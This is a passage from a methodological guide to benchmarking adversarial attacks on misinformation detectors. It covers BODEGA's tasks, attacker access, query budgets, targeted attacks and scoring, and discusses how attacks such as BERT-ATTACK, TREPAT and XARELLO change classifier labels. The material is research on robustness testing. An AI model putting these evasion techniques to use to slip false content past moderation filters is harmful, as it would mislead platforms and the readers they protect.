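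Propaganda doesn't have to be false either. One of BODEGA's non-credible examples asks what outcome would justify another American war in a region where earlier ones "left us bleeding, bankrupt, divided and disillusioned". The annotators marked it as flag-waving, though a question can't be false and many readers would agree with the sentiment. A calmly worded lie that uses none of the 14 propaganda techniques counts as credible in this task.

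In the COVID-19 task, a tweet is non-credible only if it supports the one false claim in question. Przybyła and colleagues give an example for the claim that N95 masks block few virus particles. The tweet contradicts this claim and gets the label "credible", even though it concludes that surgical masks cannot stop the spread of the disease. The label does not depend on whether that conclusion is right. Jiang and colleagues had a separate category for 175 tweets that spread a similar falsehood, for example about a different person or medicine. These would also be credible by InCrediblAE's definition.

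The right label can also change with time. Mu and colleagues cite the claim that Donald Trump had COVID-19, which was misinformation in March 2020 but not in October, when he tested positive. They therefore compared each claim only with tweets from the ten weeks before fact-checkers debunked it and the two weeks after. An evaluator who uses such a tweet years later has to judge both the tweet and any rewrite of it by what was true when the tweet was posted.

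### Separating training texts from attack texts

A classifier can look better than it is if its training data contains near-copies of the test texts. This is a particular risk with rumours, which people often repeat almost word for word. Han and colleagues cite a finding that, on average, 80% of one rumour corpus was duplicated content. BODEGA reduces the risk by putting all the *Charlie Hebdo* threads in the attack and development sets and the threads on the other five events in the training set. Kochkina and colleagues also tested their models on events absent from training, a test they consider harder but closer to real use.

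Results can depend heavily on which event is held out for testing. When Han and colleagues trained a model on four hand-labelled events and tested it on a fifth, its F1 score was 0.758 (out of 1) on *Charlie Hebdo* but only 0.242 on the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. If BODEGA had held out Ferguson instead, its victim classifiers might have been much weaker and the attack results quite different. With only one held-out event, we can't tell how much the results would vary. The 32.68% share of rumours in the table above also covers only *Charlie Hebdo* (812 of 2,485 threads). In the training threads, the share is 34.69%.

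The other splits depend on what the original organisers released. Only the training part of the propaganda corpus is public, so Przybyła and colleagues randomly set aside a fifth of its articles. Splitting by article keeps all sentences from the same article on one side of the split. The labels of FEVER's test set are secret, so its development set serves as the test set.

Przybyła and colleagues took about 400 texts from each pool of test texts for the attack set and left the rest as a development set. The fact-checking development set has 19,010 texts, and the COVID-19 task has none. They don't say whether tweets about the same claim can appear in both the training and attack sets of the COVID-19 task. If they can, the victim classifier may look more accurate than it would be on new claims, since Jiang and colleagues found that classifiers did significantly worse on claims missing from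 their training data.

### Which words the attacker may change

BODEGA lets the attacker edit every part of a text, including the Wikipedia evidence in fact checking and other users' replies in the rumour task. One of the benchmark's examples pairs the claim "Sabbir Khan directed a movie" with a sentence about his second film. BERT-ATTACK left the claim unchanged and replaced a comma in the evidence with a question mark, and the victim classifier changed its label. The evidence has 17 words and the claim has five, so the attacker has far more places to try an edit in the evidence.

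Przybyła and colleagues defend this choice as realistic. An adversary can post replies from anonymous accounts, and earlier research has explored such attacks. Fact-checking systems usually take their evidence from Wikipedia, which is subject to vandalism and has hosted entire hoax articles.

This defence shows that an adversary can influence the surrounding text, but BODEGA lets the adversary reword it directly. A Twitter user can add a reply but can't reword a stranger's. Wikipedia edits are public and other editors may undo them, so an edit helps the adversary only if the fact-checking system fetches the page before that happens.

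Editing the evidence also makes validity harder to judge. The correct label depends on how the claim relates to the evidence, so an edit to the evidence can change the correct label even when the claim stays the same. AtomEval avoids this by keeping the evidence fixed. BODEGA's software lists every successful rewrite with the changes highlighted, so users can tell edits to the claim from edits to the evidence. They could report separately how many attacks succeeded by changing the claim alone.

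### The margin of error with 400 texts

Przybyła and colleagues kept the attack sets small because some attack methods take a lot of computing. A small sample gives a less precise result. If an attack changes the labels of a share p of n texts, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a classifier's measured rate is 50% on 400 texts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is about 5 points, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 55%. At a measured rate of 90%, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Halving the margin at any given rate would take 1,600 texts.

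Comparisons between two attackers can be more precise because both work on the same texts, and precision improves the less often their results differ. If two attackers each succeed about half the time and their results differ on only 40 of the 400 texts, the margin of error for the gap between their success rates is about 3 points. If their results differ on 200 texts, as they would for two unrelated attackers, the margin is about 7 points.

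Some evaluations attack only the non-credible texts that the victim classifier labelled correctly, which leaves far fewer texts to test. In the propaganda attack set, about 122 sentences (29.42%) are non-credible, and the victim will have mislabelled some of those. Even with all 122, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, which they aren't. The *Charlie Hebdo* rumours all come from a list of 60 stories, and the propaganda sentences in the attack and development sets from about 74 articles. If an attack works on one thread about a story, it will probably work on others about the same story, so the real uncertainty is larger than these margins.

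### Long and short texts

Text length varies widely between tasks. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) reports averages of 24.4 words for propaganda, 41.3 for fact checking, 320.4 for rumours and 708.6 for hyperpartisan news.

A long text gives the attacker more words to try, and each change does less damage to the whole. One word makes up about 4% of an average propaganda sentence but only 0.14% of an average news article. Articles also tend to repeat their message, as film reviews do. With no limit on queries, BERT-ATTACK changed 90% of the labels for hyperpartisan news and 72% for propaganda, averaged over BODEGA's four victim classifiers.

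However, finding the right word in a long text takes more queries. BERT-ATTACK first removes words one at a time to see which ones affect the classifier's output, and this step alone takes hundreds of queries for a 700-word article. Przybyła and colleagues allowed only 50 queries per text. With that limit, BERT-ATTACK changed 35% of BERT's labels for propaganda, 31% for fact checking and 5% for rumours, but failed on all 400 news articles. Hyperpartisan news can therefore be the easiest or the hardest task, depending on how many queries the attacker is allowed.

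Rumour threads are difficult to attack even without a limit, and BERT-ATTACK changed only 62% of their labels. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread may give its own hint about the story's credibility, so the attacker has to alter many posts. Twitter's informal language may also hamper attackers whose language models were trained on well-edited text.

The BiLSTM victim processes at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the last 200 or so words of an average news article don't affect its output. An attacker wastes queries by changing them.

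### Language and age of the corpora

All five tasks are in English, and their results may not carry over to other languages. In Polish, for example, a new noun can require different endings on the words around it, so swapping a single word could leave an obvious mistake where the same swap in English would go unnoticed.

Evaluators could build similar tasks from material in other languages. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (Barrón-Cedeño, Alam and colleagues, 2024) describes competitions that together covered 15 languages. One used news articles in 13 languages, including Arabic, Polish and Slovene, with passages marked like those in the English propaganda corpus. Evaluators could split these articles into sentences in the same way.

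The resulting tasks wouldn't be directly comparable with BODEGA's, because the annotation scheme has 23 techniques instead of 14. The density of marked passages also varies widely, with about 46 per article in the Slovene test set and about 20 in the Polish training set, so the share of non-credible sentences would probably differ too. For hyperpartisan news, *DpgMedia2019* offers more than 100,000 Dutch articles with publisher labels and 776 that readers judged individually.

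The English corpora are also getting old. The rumour threads date from 2013 to 2015, and the tweets that Jiang and colleagues collected are from 2020. A classifier trained on such texts learns the names and controversies of those years, which may help little with current ones. The training data of newer language models may also include these public datasets, perhaps with their labels. If so, those models would do better on the benchmark than on texts outside their training data.

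## Setting the attacker's goal, access and number of tries

After choosing the texts, evaluators must decide which label changes count as success, what the attacker knows about the victim classifier, and how many queries the attacker may make per text. These settings can matter as much as the choice of attack. In published tests, changing one of them has doubled an attack's score or reduced it to zero.

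### White-box, black-box and grey-box access

In a white-box test, the attacker can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore calculate how each word affects the output and change the most influential ones. In a black-box test, the attacker knows nothing about how the model works and can only submit texts and look at the output.

Przybyła and colleagues consider neither realistic for a social network's content filter. Platforms don't usually share their models and probably update them often, so an attacker is unlikely to have the weights. But an attacker is also unlikely to know nothing, because developers tend to copy whichever design is currently the most successful. Someone could reasonably guess that a filter uses BERT or a similar language model. BODEGA therefore gives the attacker grey-box access, which consists of:

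- the victim's label for any text, along with the score behind it
- a general description of the victim's design
- the training, development and attack sets.

The argument about popular designs justifies only the second item. A platform has no obvious reason to publish its training data or show users a score. In practice, BODEGA's eight attackers are general-purpose programs that make little use of the extra information, though seven of them rely on the score to choose their next edit. The eighth, SCPN, paraphrases whole sentences without using the score.

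The terms also vary between papers. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a defence against adversarial texts, calls its setting black-box even though the attacker sees confidence scores. So does *RedHerring Attack* (2025), which cites the papers behind BERT-ATTACK and several other programs that BODEGA runs as grey-box attackers. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses "grey-box" for BeamAttack, a word-replacement program first entered in the InCrediblAE contest. Anyone comparing two results has to check what each attacker could see.

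### Seeing the score or only the decision

The score is probably the most useful thing BODEGA gives the attacker. Suppose a victim classifier gives a sentence a 95% probability of being propaganda, and the label changes only if the attacker makes three particular edits out of 20 possible ones. Each of these three edits also lowers the score a little on its own. An attacker that sees the score can try the 20 edits one at a time, then combine the three that lowered it, which takes 21 queries in total.

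An attacker that sees only the decision gets the same answer, "propaganda", for all 20 single edits and can't tell which ones to combine. If it tried the 1,140 possible combinations of three edits in random order, it would need about 570 queries on average. Real programs that work from decisions alone use more efficient searches, but they still get less information from each query.

A real user usually sees only the decision, for example that a post was rejected. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge in the BODEGA paper that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. In their later study with a 50-query limit, they explain that they deliberately kept the classifier's score available to the attacker. A platform can run a score-based attack on its own classifier, but an outsider can't use it directly against the platform.

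*Toward a Safer Web* (2025) criticises many attack studies for assuming access to scores and for ignoring query limits and the cost of access. BODEGA results are a better guide to what a platform's own testers could find than to what an ordinary user could. But hiding the score isn't a complete defence. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) reports an average success rate of 46.92% against four misinformation detectors, using only their true-or-false decisions.

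### Which changes of label count

An untargeted attack in BODEGA covers the whole attack set, and any change of label counts as a success. A targeted attack covers only the non-credible texts that the victim had labelled correctly. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "targeted" usually just means that the attacker wants one specific output.) The two attacks therefore count different events:

| Correct label | Victim's original label | What a change of label means | Counts in |
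|---|---|---|---|
| Non-credible | Non-credible | A text the victim had caught gets through | Both |
| Non-credible | Credible | The victim catches a text it had missed | Untargeted only |
| Credible | Credible | The victim flags an acceptable text | Untargeted only |
| Credible | Non-credible | A false alarm disappears | Untargeted only |

Only the first row describes what someone spreading false news wants. In the second, the "successful" attack has got the author's own post flagged.

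The next table shows how much the attacker's goal affects the results. It gives the highest BODEGA score achieved by any of the eight attackers, first for untargeted attacks and then for targeted ones. The score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more successful attacks. The victim models are BiLSTM, BERT and two sizes of Google's Gemma language model, all trained for the task.

| Victim | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
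|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.41 | 0.20 → 0.39 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 → 0.31 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.21 → 0.44 |

Targeting raises the score for every victim on rumours and lowers it for every victim on fact checking. On hyperpartisan news, Przybyła and colleagues write in the BODEGA paper that the targeted attack is harder for every victim except BERT, but in their table BERT's score falls from 0.60 to 0.57 and only Gemma 2B's rises, from 0.55 to 0.57. The full results in the appendix match the table, so the text probably names the wrong model. They also write that the untargeted attack is always much harder on propaganda, although BERT's score is 0.50 for both attacks.

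Part of the increase on rumours comes from a change in which attacker performs best. Against BiLSTM, the best untargeted attacker is Genetic, which repeatedly combines its most promising word replacements. The best targeted attacker is DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters. BERT-ATTACK's score rises from 0.29 to 0.43, so an evaluator who ran only BERT-ATTACK would see about half the increase.

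### Why the effect goes both ways

The effect of targeting depends on which of the two labels is easier to change. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) gives some of the BODEGA results to three decimal places, which is precise enough to estimate how many texts each targeted attack covered.

The figures imply that BiLSTM had correctly flagged 75 of about 136 rumour threads, and that DeepWordBug changed the label of 68 of those 75, or 91%. If it was equally successful on these threads in the untargeted test, it changed only about 33 of the other 340 threads, or 10%. The reason may be that BiLSTM labels a thread credible unless certain words suggest a rumour, since a misspelling can hide such a word but will rarely create one.

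In fact checking, the pattern is reversed. BERT-ATTACK changed the label of 62% of the refuted claims that BERT had caught. By the same calculation, it changed the label of about 90% of the remaining texts, nearly all of which were supported claims. A claim is supported only if it agrees with its evidence, and replacing a name or number in either can easily break that agreement. Some of these rewrites may no longer be supported, so the victim's new label for them would be correct.

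Targeted attacks also test each victim on different texts. BERT had caught 100 of the rumour threads, and BiLSTM had caught 75. A classifier that catches only the most blatant rumours could look robust because its scores for them are far above the threshold. Evaluators can check for this by also comparing the victims on the texts that all of them caught.

The attacker's goal can also change the size of a headline result. The BODEGA paper reports that attacks on Gemma are up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure comes from the targeted fact-checking test, where the scores are 0.52 for Gemma 7B and 0.41 for BERT. In the untargeted test, the scores are 0.58 and 0.53, so attacks on Gemma are only 9% more successful.

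A platform that wants to know whether false posts can get past its filter needs the result of the targeted attack. The untargeted attack is more useful for comparing attack programs because it uses every text, which gives a more precise figure.

### Recording queries without limiting them

BODEGA doesn't limit the number of queries, but it reports the average per text, including texts on which the attack failed. The averages range from about 11 for SCPN on rumours to about 4,500 for Genetic's targeted attack on BERT with hyperpartisan news.

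Przybyła and colleagues do not limit the number of queries because services differ widely in how many submissions they allow, and because an attacker with the victim's training data could train a substitute classifier and query it as often as they liked without the platform noticing.

A substitute classifier helps the attacker only if rewrites that fool it also fool the real classifier. The BODEGA paper predicts that classifiers built on BERT will share weaknesses, while *Know Thine Enemy* describes adversarial examples as working only on the model they were found for. If the BODEGA paper is right, limiting queries to the real classifier offers less protection than it seems.

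### What happens with a cap of 50

Przybyła and colleagues argue that a platform would block anyone who submitted thousands of versions of a post. Their study capped attackers at 50 queries per text and introduced TREPAT, which uses a language model to paraphrase parts of a text. TREPAT-simple submits the paraphrases as they are, while TREPAT-full breaks them into smaller edits and uses the victim classifier's score to decide which to keep. The study first appeared in 2024, and a revised version was published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

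The table below gives BODEGA scores for untargeted attacks on BERT. The second column comes from the original BODEGA tests, with the average number of queries in brackets. "Random order" is a modified BERT-ATTACK that picks words at random instead of first testing which ones matter.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no cap | BERT-ATTACK, 50 | Random order, 50 | TREPAT-simple, 50 | TREPAT-full, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
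| Propaganda | 0.43 (80) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 (147) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Rumours | 0.18 (774) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 (648) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

On hyperpartisan news, BERT-ATTACK's score falls from 0.60 to zero because its first step uses up all 50 queries. Picking words at random instead lets it change some labels, for a score of 0.07. But on fact checking, picking words at random lowers the score from 0.23 to 0.12, so the first step is worth the queries it uses when the text is short.

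TREPAT-simple changed 30% of the labels on hyperpartisan news and scored 0.26. A paraphrase can alter several words in one query, which helps when the text is long and the attacker has few tries. Altering several words at once is a disadvantage on single sentences. TREPAT-simple changed 56% of the propaganda labels, compared with BERT-ATTACK's 35%, but scored lower because its rewrites were much further from the originals.

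A version of TREPAT scored best in 15 of the 16 combinations of four victims and four tasks, counting one tie. Human annotators also chose TREPAT's rewrites more often as the ones that better kept the meaning.

Przybyła and colleagues then repeated the comparison with caps of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging over all victims and tasks. TREPAT was clearly ahead at the first three caps, but BeamAttack, which was designed for unlimited queries, had the advantage at 250. Which attack is best therefore depends on the query limit the evaluator sets.

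The comparison at 50 queries may also be somewhat unfair to BeamAttack. Przybyła and colleagues ran it with its lightest settings but did not otherwise adapt it to the cap, and they expect tuning would improve it. A real adversary who knew the limit would presumably adapt to it, so a poor score at 50 may reflect how an attack program uses its queries more than how robust the victim classifier is.

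Extra queries also help attackers who see only the classifier's decisions. In tests on film and business reviews, *LBA* (2026) found that its decision-only attack kept improving as the query budget grew.

### Where the figure of 50 came from

Przybyła and colleagues write that social media companies don't disclose how many posts a user may submit, and they estimate the limit at 10 to 100 a day. They cite help pages from two companies whose tools schedule social media posts. One of these pages, Buffer's *Daily posting limits*, currently lists 25 posts per 24 hours for TikTok, 35 for Facebook, 50 for Instagram and 250 for Threads. But Buffer sets these limits for its own customers and says they follow each network's guidelines. Posts that a user publishes directly on the network don't count toward them.

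At least one network, X, publishes its limits on a help page. Unverified accounts can make 50 original posts and 200 replies a day. The limit on original posts happens to match the cap, but it is recent. According to heise's *X: Unverified users may only post 50 times per day* (2026), the same page listed a limit of 2,400 posts a day for every account until May 2026. X's published limit was therefore 48 times the cap when the TREPAT study came out at EMNLP.

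A posting limit is also a poor guide to how many times someone can try to get past a filter. A platform might suspend an account after five rejected versions of the same post, long before the user reaches 50, but a group with 20 accounts can submit 20 times as many posts as one user. The cap of 50 queries also applies to each text separately, so an attack on 400 texts could take 20,000 queries. An unverified X account making only original posts would need 400 days to submit that many.

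The limit of 50 queries is therefore an assumption, though a more realistic one than allowing thousands. The results at 10, 100 and 250 queries show how much the findings depend on this limit. An evaluator testing a particular service should instead use that service's own rules on repeated and rejected posts.

### Attackers that practise first

BERT-ATTACK and TREPAT start from scratch with every text. *Know Thine Enemy* introduced XARELLO, an attacker that first trains on other texts against the same victim classifier and learns which kinds of change tend to work. Przybyła and colleagues built it to represent experienced groups such as Russia's Internet Research Agency, which can learn a platform's weaknesses over time.

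XARELLO practises by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives a reward when an action works. Here, the reward depends on how far a word replacement moves the victim's score towards the other label. After practice, the program stops learning, and the evaluators run it on BODEGA's usual attack set. These are its untargeted results against BERT:

| Task | BERT-ATTACK: score (queries) | XARELLO without practice | XARELLO after practice |
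|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.429 (80.2) | 0.360 (89.8) | 0.512 (30.2) |
| Fact checking | 0.535 (146.7) | 0.559 (74.1) | 0.773 (7.4) |
| Rumours | 0.181 (774.3) | 0.145 (763.5) | 0.227 (631.7) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.601 (648.4) | 0.340 (599.8) | 0.341 (564.4) |

On fact checking, XARELLO changed 99.5% of the labels and needed an average of 7.4 queries per text, compared with 146.7 for BERT-ATTACK. Without practice, XARELLO needed 74.1 queries, so about half of the reduction comes from the way it searches. Practice then reduced the number by a factor of ten.

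The targeted result is more worrying for a platform. XARELLO changed the label of every refuted claim that BERT had correctly classified, using an average of 8.1 queries. BERT-ATTACK changed 62% of them, using an average of 207 queries.

Practice made almost no difference on hyperpartisan news, where XARELLO scored well below BERT-ATTACK. A news article often fills the program's whole window of 512 tokens, and XARELLO considers 20 replacements for each token, so it has about 10,000 possible first edits. During practice it can make at most five edits before starting again, which is rarely enough to change an article's label. Przybyła and colleagues suggest allowing longer practice attempts.

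### The cost of practice

The figure of 7.4 queries leaves out the practice phase. For fact checking, XARELLO practised on 3,200 texts in 20 rounds. In each round it made five attempts at every text, with up to five edits per attempt, and each edit required a query. Multiplying these settings gives an upper limit that Przybyła and colleagues don't state themselves:

3,200 texts × 20 rounds × 25 tries = 1,600,000 queries.

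Even if every attempt had succeeded with its first edit, the total would be 320,000. The evaluators also checked progress after each round on 400 other texts, which could add up to 200,000 queries.

On fact checking, XARELLO uses about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK. It would have to attack roughly 2,300 to 11,500 texts to save as many queries as it made while practising, even without counting the progress checks. The attack set has only 405 texts. Divided among them, the practice queries come to about 790 to 3,950 per text, many more than BERT-ATTACK uses.

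A large operation might post that many texts, and it could learn from its past posts instead of running a separate practice phase. But it would have to do so before the platform retrained its classifier, since a new version may have different weaknesses. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the threat depends on how well such groups retain what they learn and how often platforms update their models. They test XARELLO on the same unchanged classifier it practised on, so they don't measure how quickly its advantage would fade as the classifier was updated.

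XARELLO also relied on the victim's score during practice. An outside group would usually know only whether each post was accepted, so it would probably need more practice to learn the same things.

### What to report about the attacker

Leaving out one of these settings can make a result hard to interpret. The TREPAT study, for example, doesn't specify whether its attacks were targeted. Readers can work this out only because the reported percentages fit the full attack sets. BERT-ATTACK's 34.62% on propaganda is 144 of the 416 sentences.

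An evaluation report should therefore state:

- **Access:** whether the attacker saw scores or only decisions, and whether it had the victim's training data or a substitute classifier. "Black-box" alone doesn't settle this.
- **Goal:** which changes of label counted, and how many texts the attack covered for each victim.
- **Budget:** the maximum number of queries per text, the average number used, and whether that average includes failed attacks.
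- **Practice:** how many queries the attacker made before the test, and whether anyone retrained the victim in between.

Publishing the number of queries behind each successful rewrite also helps. An average of 147 could mean that nearly every text took about 147 queries, or that most took 30 and a few took more than a thousand. With the individual numbers, a platform that allows 20 queries can count the successes within that limit without running the attack again. The count will be too low for attackers that would adapt their search to a known limit.

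## Scoring a rewritten text

An attacker with no limit on its edits can nearly always change the classifier's label, for instance by replacing a false post with a weather forecast. A scoring rule therefore has to account for how much of the original is left.

### Setting a limit on change

The usual method fixes a limit in advance. Evaluators choose a measure of similarity, sim(x, x*), and a minimum value t, and they reject every rewrite that falls below it. They then count the changed labels among the texts that the victim had labelled correctly:

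success rate at t = (correctly labelled texts where f(x*) ≠ f(x) and sim(x, x*) ≥ t) / (all correctly labelled texts).

Some papers report the fall in accuracy instead. If a classifier labels 90% of texts correctly and the attack changes half of those labels, its accuracy falls to 45%.

*CAMOUFLAGE*, the attack on misinformation detectors that uses only the detectors' decisions, sets minimum scores for cosine similarity and BERTScore. For cosine similarity, a language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. BERTScore compares the two texts token by token.

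Choosing t is difficult because a cosine similarity of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular kind of change, and the same value can mean different things for different texts. In the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues ask how many words someone could swap in a real news article before it lost its credibility. There is no general answer, since a limit that suits a 700-word article might let an attacker replace the only word that matters in a one-sentence claim.

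### How much depends on the limit

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, by Morris, Lifland and colleagues, showed in 2020 how much the choice of limit can affect the result. They examined Genetic, which BODEGA also runs, and TextFooler, which had higher published success rates. Both programs replace words with synonyms. TextFooler accepted replacements with a cosine similarity to the original word of at least 0.5, while Genetic required at least 0.75.

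Both programs were supposed to preserve meaning but often didn't. In one case, TextFooler turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the new wording is negative.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed 4 as the minimum average for an acceptable attack. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and Genetic's 2.70, even though Genetic has the stricter limit on single words. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler benefited from a second check, which compares whole sentences. A limit on one measure may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the rewrites.

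"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" uses human ratings to set better limits for TextFooler, requiring a minimum similarity of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and adds a grammar checker. With these changes, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Most of the fall came from the word limit. On sentences from film reviews, the success rate was 10.6% with all three checks, 11.6% without the grammar checker, 28.7% without the sentence limit and 52.9% without the word limit.

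The stricter limits also made it possible to compare the two programs fairly. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on the film-review sentences under the same limits:

| Limits on change | TextFooler's search | Genetic's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter limits | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Genetic's search was slightly better under both sets of limits, although it needed far more queries. TextFooler had led in the published results because it accepted worse rewrites. Changing the limits shifted the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for changing the search method.

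*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about attacks on tasks such as sentiment classification. Most of the methods it tested could fool the classifier, but the rewrites often sounded unnatural or no longer matched the original label.

Human ratings can improve a limit, but the result may not suit other texts. Morris and colleagues tuned theirs on reviews, and even there the new rewrites averaged 3.94 on one of three datasets, just short of the target. Nobody has shown that 0.98 is right for propaganda or rumours. Under a fixed limit, a rewrite at 0.981 also counts as a full success and one at 0.979 as a failure, though no reader could tell the two apart.

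A benchmark can report results at several similarity thresholds instead of one. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) does this for its attack's success rate, so readers can see how quickly the rate falls as the threshold rises. But this doesn't help if the similarity measure is poor. The paper questions whether either cosine similarity or BERTScore reflects the quality of adversarial examples, partly because earlier research suggests that BERT doesn't capture negation.

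### BODEGA's reversal

BODEGA requires a rewritten text to change the classifier's label, then grades its similarity to the original. The usual method is to require a minimum similarity and count the changed labels. Przybyła and colleagues grade similarity so that they don't have to choose a minimum for every task.

Each rewrite receives three scores:

- The **confusion score** is 1 if f(x*) differs from f(x) and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker that returns no rewrite also gets 0.
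- The **semantic score** estimates how far the rewrite keeps the meaning, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical).
- The **character score** measures how similar the two texts are as strings of characters, again from 0 to 1.

The BODEGA score of the rewrite is their product:

BODEGA score(x, x*) = confusion score × semantic score × character score.

The result for an attack is the average of these products over the whole attack set, or over the eligible texts if the attack is targeted. An average of 1 would mean the attacker changed every label without visibly changing any text, which Przybyła and colleagues call unachievable in practice.

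The score multiplies three parts, so a rewrite must do well on all of them to score well. An exact copy of the original scores 0 because its label stays the same. A text that changes the label but shares nothing with the original also scores 0.

### Estimating the meaning with BLEURT

The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model built at Google to grade machine translation and other generated text. It takes a reference sentence and a candidate sentence and predicts how highly a person would rate the candidate. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained it in two stages, starting from the language model BERT.

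They first took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions by blanking out words and filling them in with BERT, translating passages into another language and back, or deleting words at random. They trained the model to predict each pair's scores on several automatic measures, such as word overlap. The model also had to predict whether a separate classifier would label one sentence as following from the other or contradicting it. In the second stage, they trained the model on people's ratings of real translations.

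On translations into English from a 2017 competition, BLEURT's scores had an average correlation of 0.818 with human ratings, compared with 0.475 for BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap. BODEGA uses a newer version, BLEURT-20, and sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. Przybyła and colleagues hoped that BLEURT's training on contradictions would help it detect small edits that reverse a meaning, such as an added "not". They also tried BERTScore and another similarity model, but found no decisive evidence that any of these measures was better than the others.

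The correlation of 0.818 may not hold for adversarial examples, because translation systems make different mistakes from a program that searches for the one word that changes a classifier's label. Google Research also warns in its instructions for the software that BLEURT scores are noisy, and recommends averaging them over many sentences. BODEGA averages them, which reduces random errors but can't remove a consistent error, such as rating every changed date too highly.

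BLEURT's ratings also mix meaning with fluency. According to Google Research, people who judged whether a translation expressed the right meaning tended to give higher marks to fluent English. This could explain some of the results for DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters. Its successful rewrites have average character scores of at least 0.96 on every task, but their semantic scores range from 0.70 to 0.83. A reader can usually work out a misspelled word, so the semantic scores may underestimate how well the rewrites preserve meaning.

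### Longer texts

BLEURT compares single sentences, but most of BODEGA's texts are longer. The benchmark therefore splits the original and the rewritten text into sentences, uses character comparison to pair each sentence with its closest match in the other version, and averages the BLEURT scores of the pairs. Propaganda texts are already single sentences, so they need no splitting. For fact checking, the benchmark separates the claim from its evidence and compares each part with its counterpart.

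Averaging sentence scores can hide a serious change in a long text. Suppose an article has 30 sentences and the attacker reverses the meaning of one. If that sentence scores 0.1 against its original and the others score 1, the average is 0.97. This is reasonable if the sentence was a minor detail, but the average would be the same if the sentence contained the article's main allegation.

Fact checking has a similar problem even though its texts are short. If the attacker changes only the claim, and its similarity falls to 0.6, the unchanged evidence raises the semantic score to about 0.8, although only the claim matters to someone who wants to spread it.

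### Counting changed characters

The character score uses Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance. This is the smallest number of single-character additions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. BODEGA divides it by the length of the longer text:

character score = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.

BODEGA ignores differences in capitals and spacing here, because many attack programs introduce them by accident.

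Przybyła and colleagues included the character score mainly for edits that exploit visual resemblance, such as writing "ca||" for "call". That edit replaces two characters, so a 131-character sentence would score 0.985. BLEURT may not recognise the altered word, although a reader would.

The character score can't make up for a low semantic score, because the two are multiplied together and the character score is never greater than 1. It favors lookalike edits only by reducing the total less for them than for other edits. The edit distance takes no account of what the characters look like, so replacing "l" with "z" counts the same as replacing it with "|".

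### Scoring the "Despite" example

The sentence in which BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given" has 131 characters. Turning one word into the other takes six edits: replace D with G, delete e, s and p, replace t with v, and add n at the end. The letters i and e stay. The character score is therefore

1 − 6/131 = 0.954.

The label changed, so the confusion score is 1. Przybyła and colleagues don't report a semantic score for this rewrite. Assuming it was 0.85, the BODEGA score is

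1 × 0.85 × 0.954 = 0.81.

The total depends mostly on that assumption. BERT-ATTACK's semantic score on propaganda averaged 0.72 against the same victim, which would make the total 0.69.

A more faithful replacement could have had a lower character score. "Notwithstanding" means much the same as "despite" and keeps the contrast that "given" removes, but it takes 13 edits and lengthens the sentence to 139 characters, so its character score is 0.906. It would need a semantic score of about 0.89 to reach the same total of 0.81.

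### How failures affect the average

A text whose label stays the same scores zero and still counts toward the average. If an attacker succeeds on four texts out of ten and each successful rewrite scores 0.81, the average is (4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0) / 10 ≈ 0.32. An average of 0.32 may therefore come from a few very good rewrites or many poor ones.

BODEGA also reports the three parts separately. The average confusion score covers all the texts and equals the share of labels changed. The semantic and character averages cover only the successful rewrites. An attacker that succeeds only on texts that need a single edit will therefore seem to change texts very little, because those two averages leave out the harder texts.

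Multiplying the three averages gives roughly the overall score. For BERT-ATTACK on hyperpartisan news, the averages are 0.90, 0.63 and 0.97. Their product is 0.55, and the reported score is 0.56. Small differences are normal because the average of products isn't exactly the product of the averages.

BODEGA gives zeros only to failed attacks, so any rewrite that changes the label and keeps some resemblance to the original scores more than giving up would. Attackers designed to do well on the benchmark therefore have a reason to keep altering a text well after its message is lost. Under a fixed limit on distortion, they would gain nothing from such a rewrite.

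### Two equal scores with different meanings

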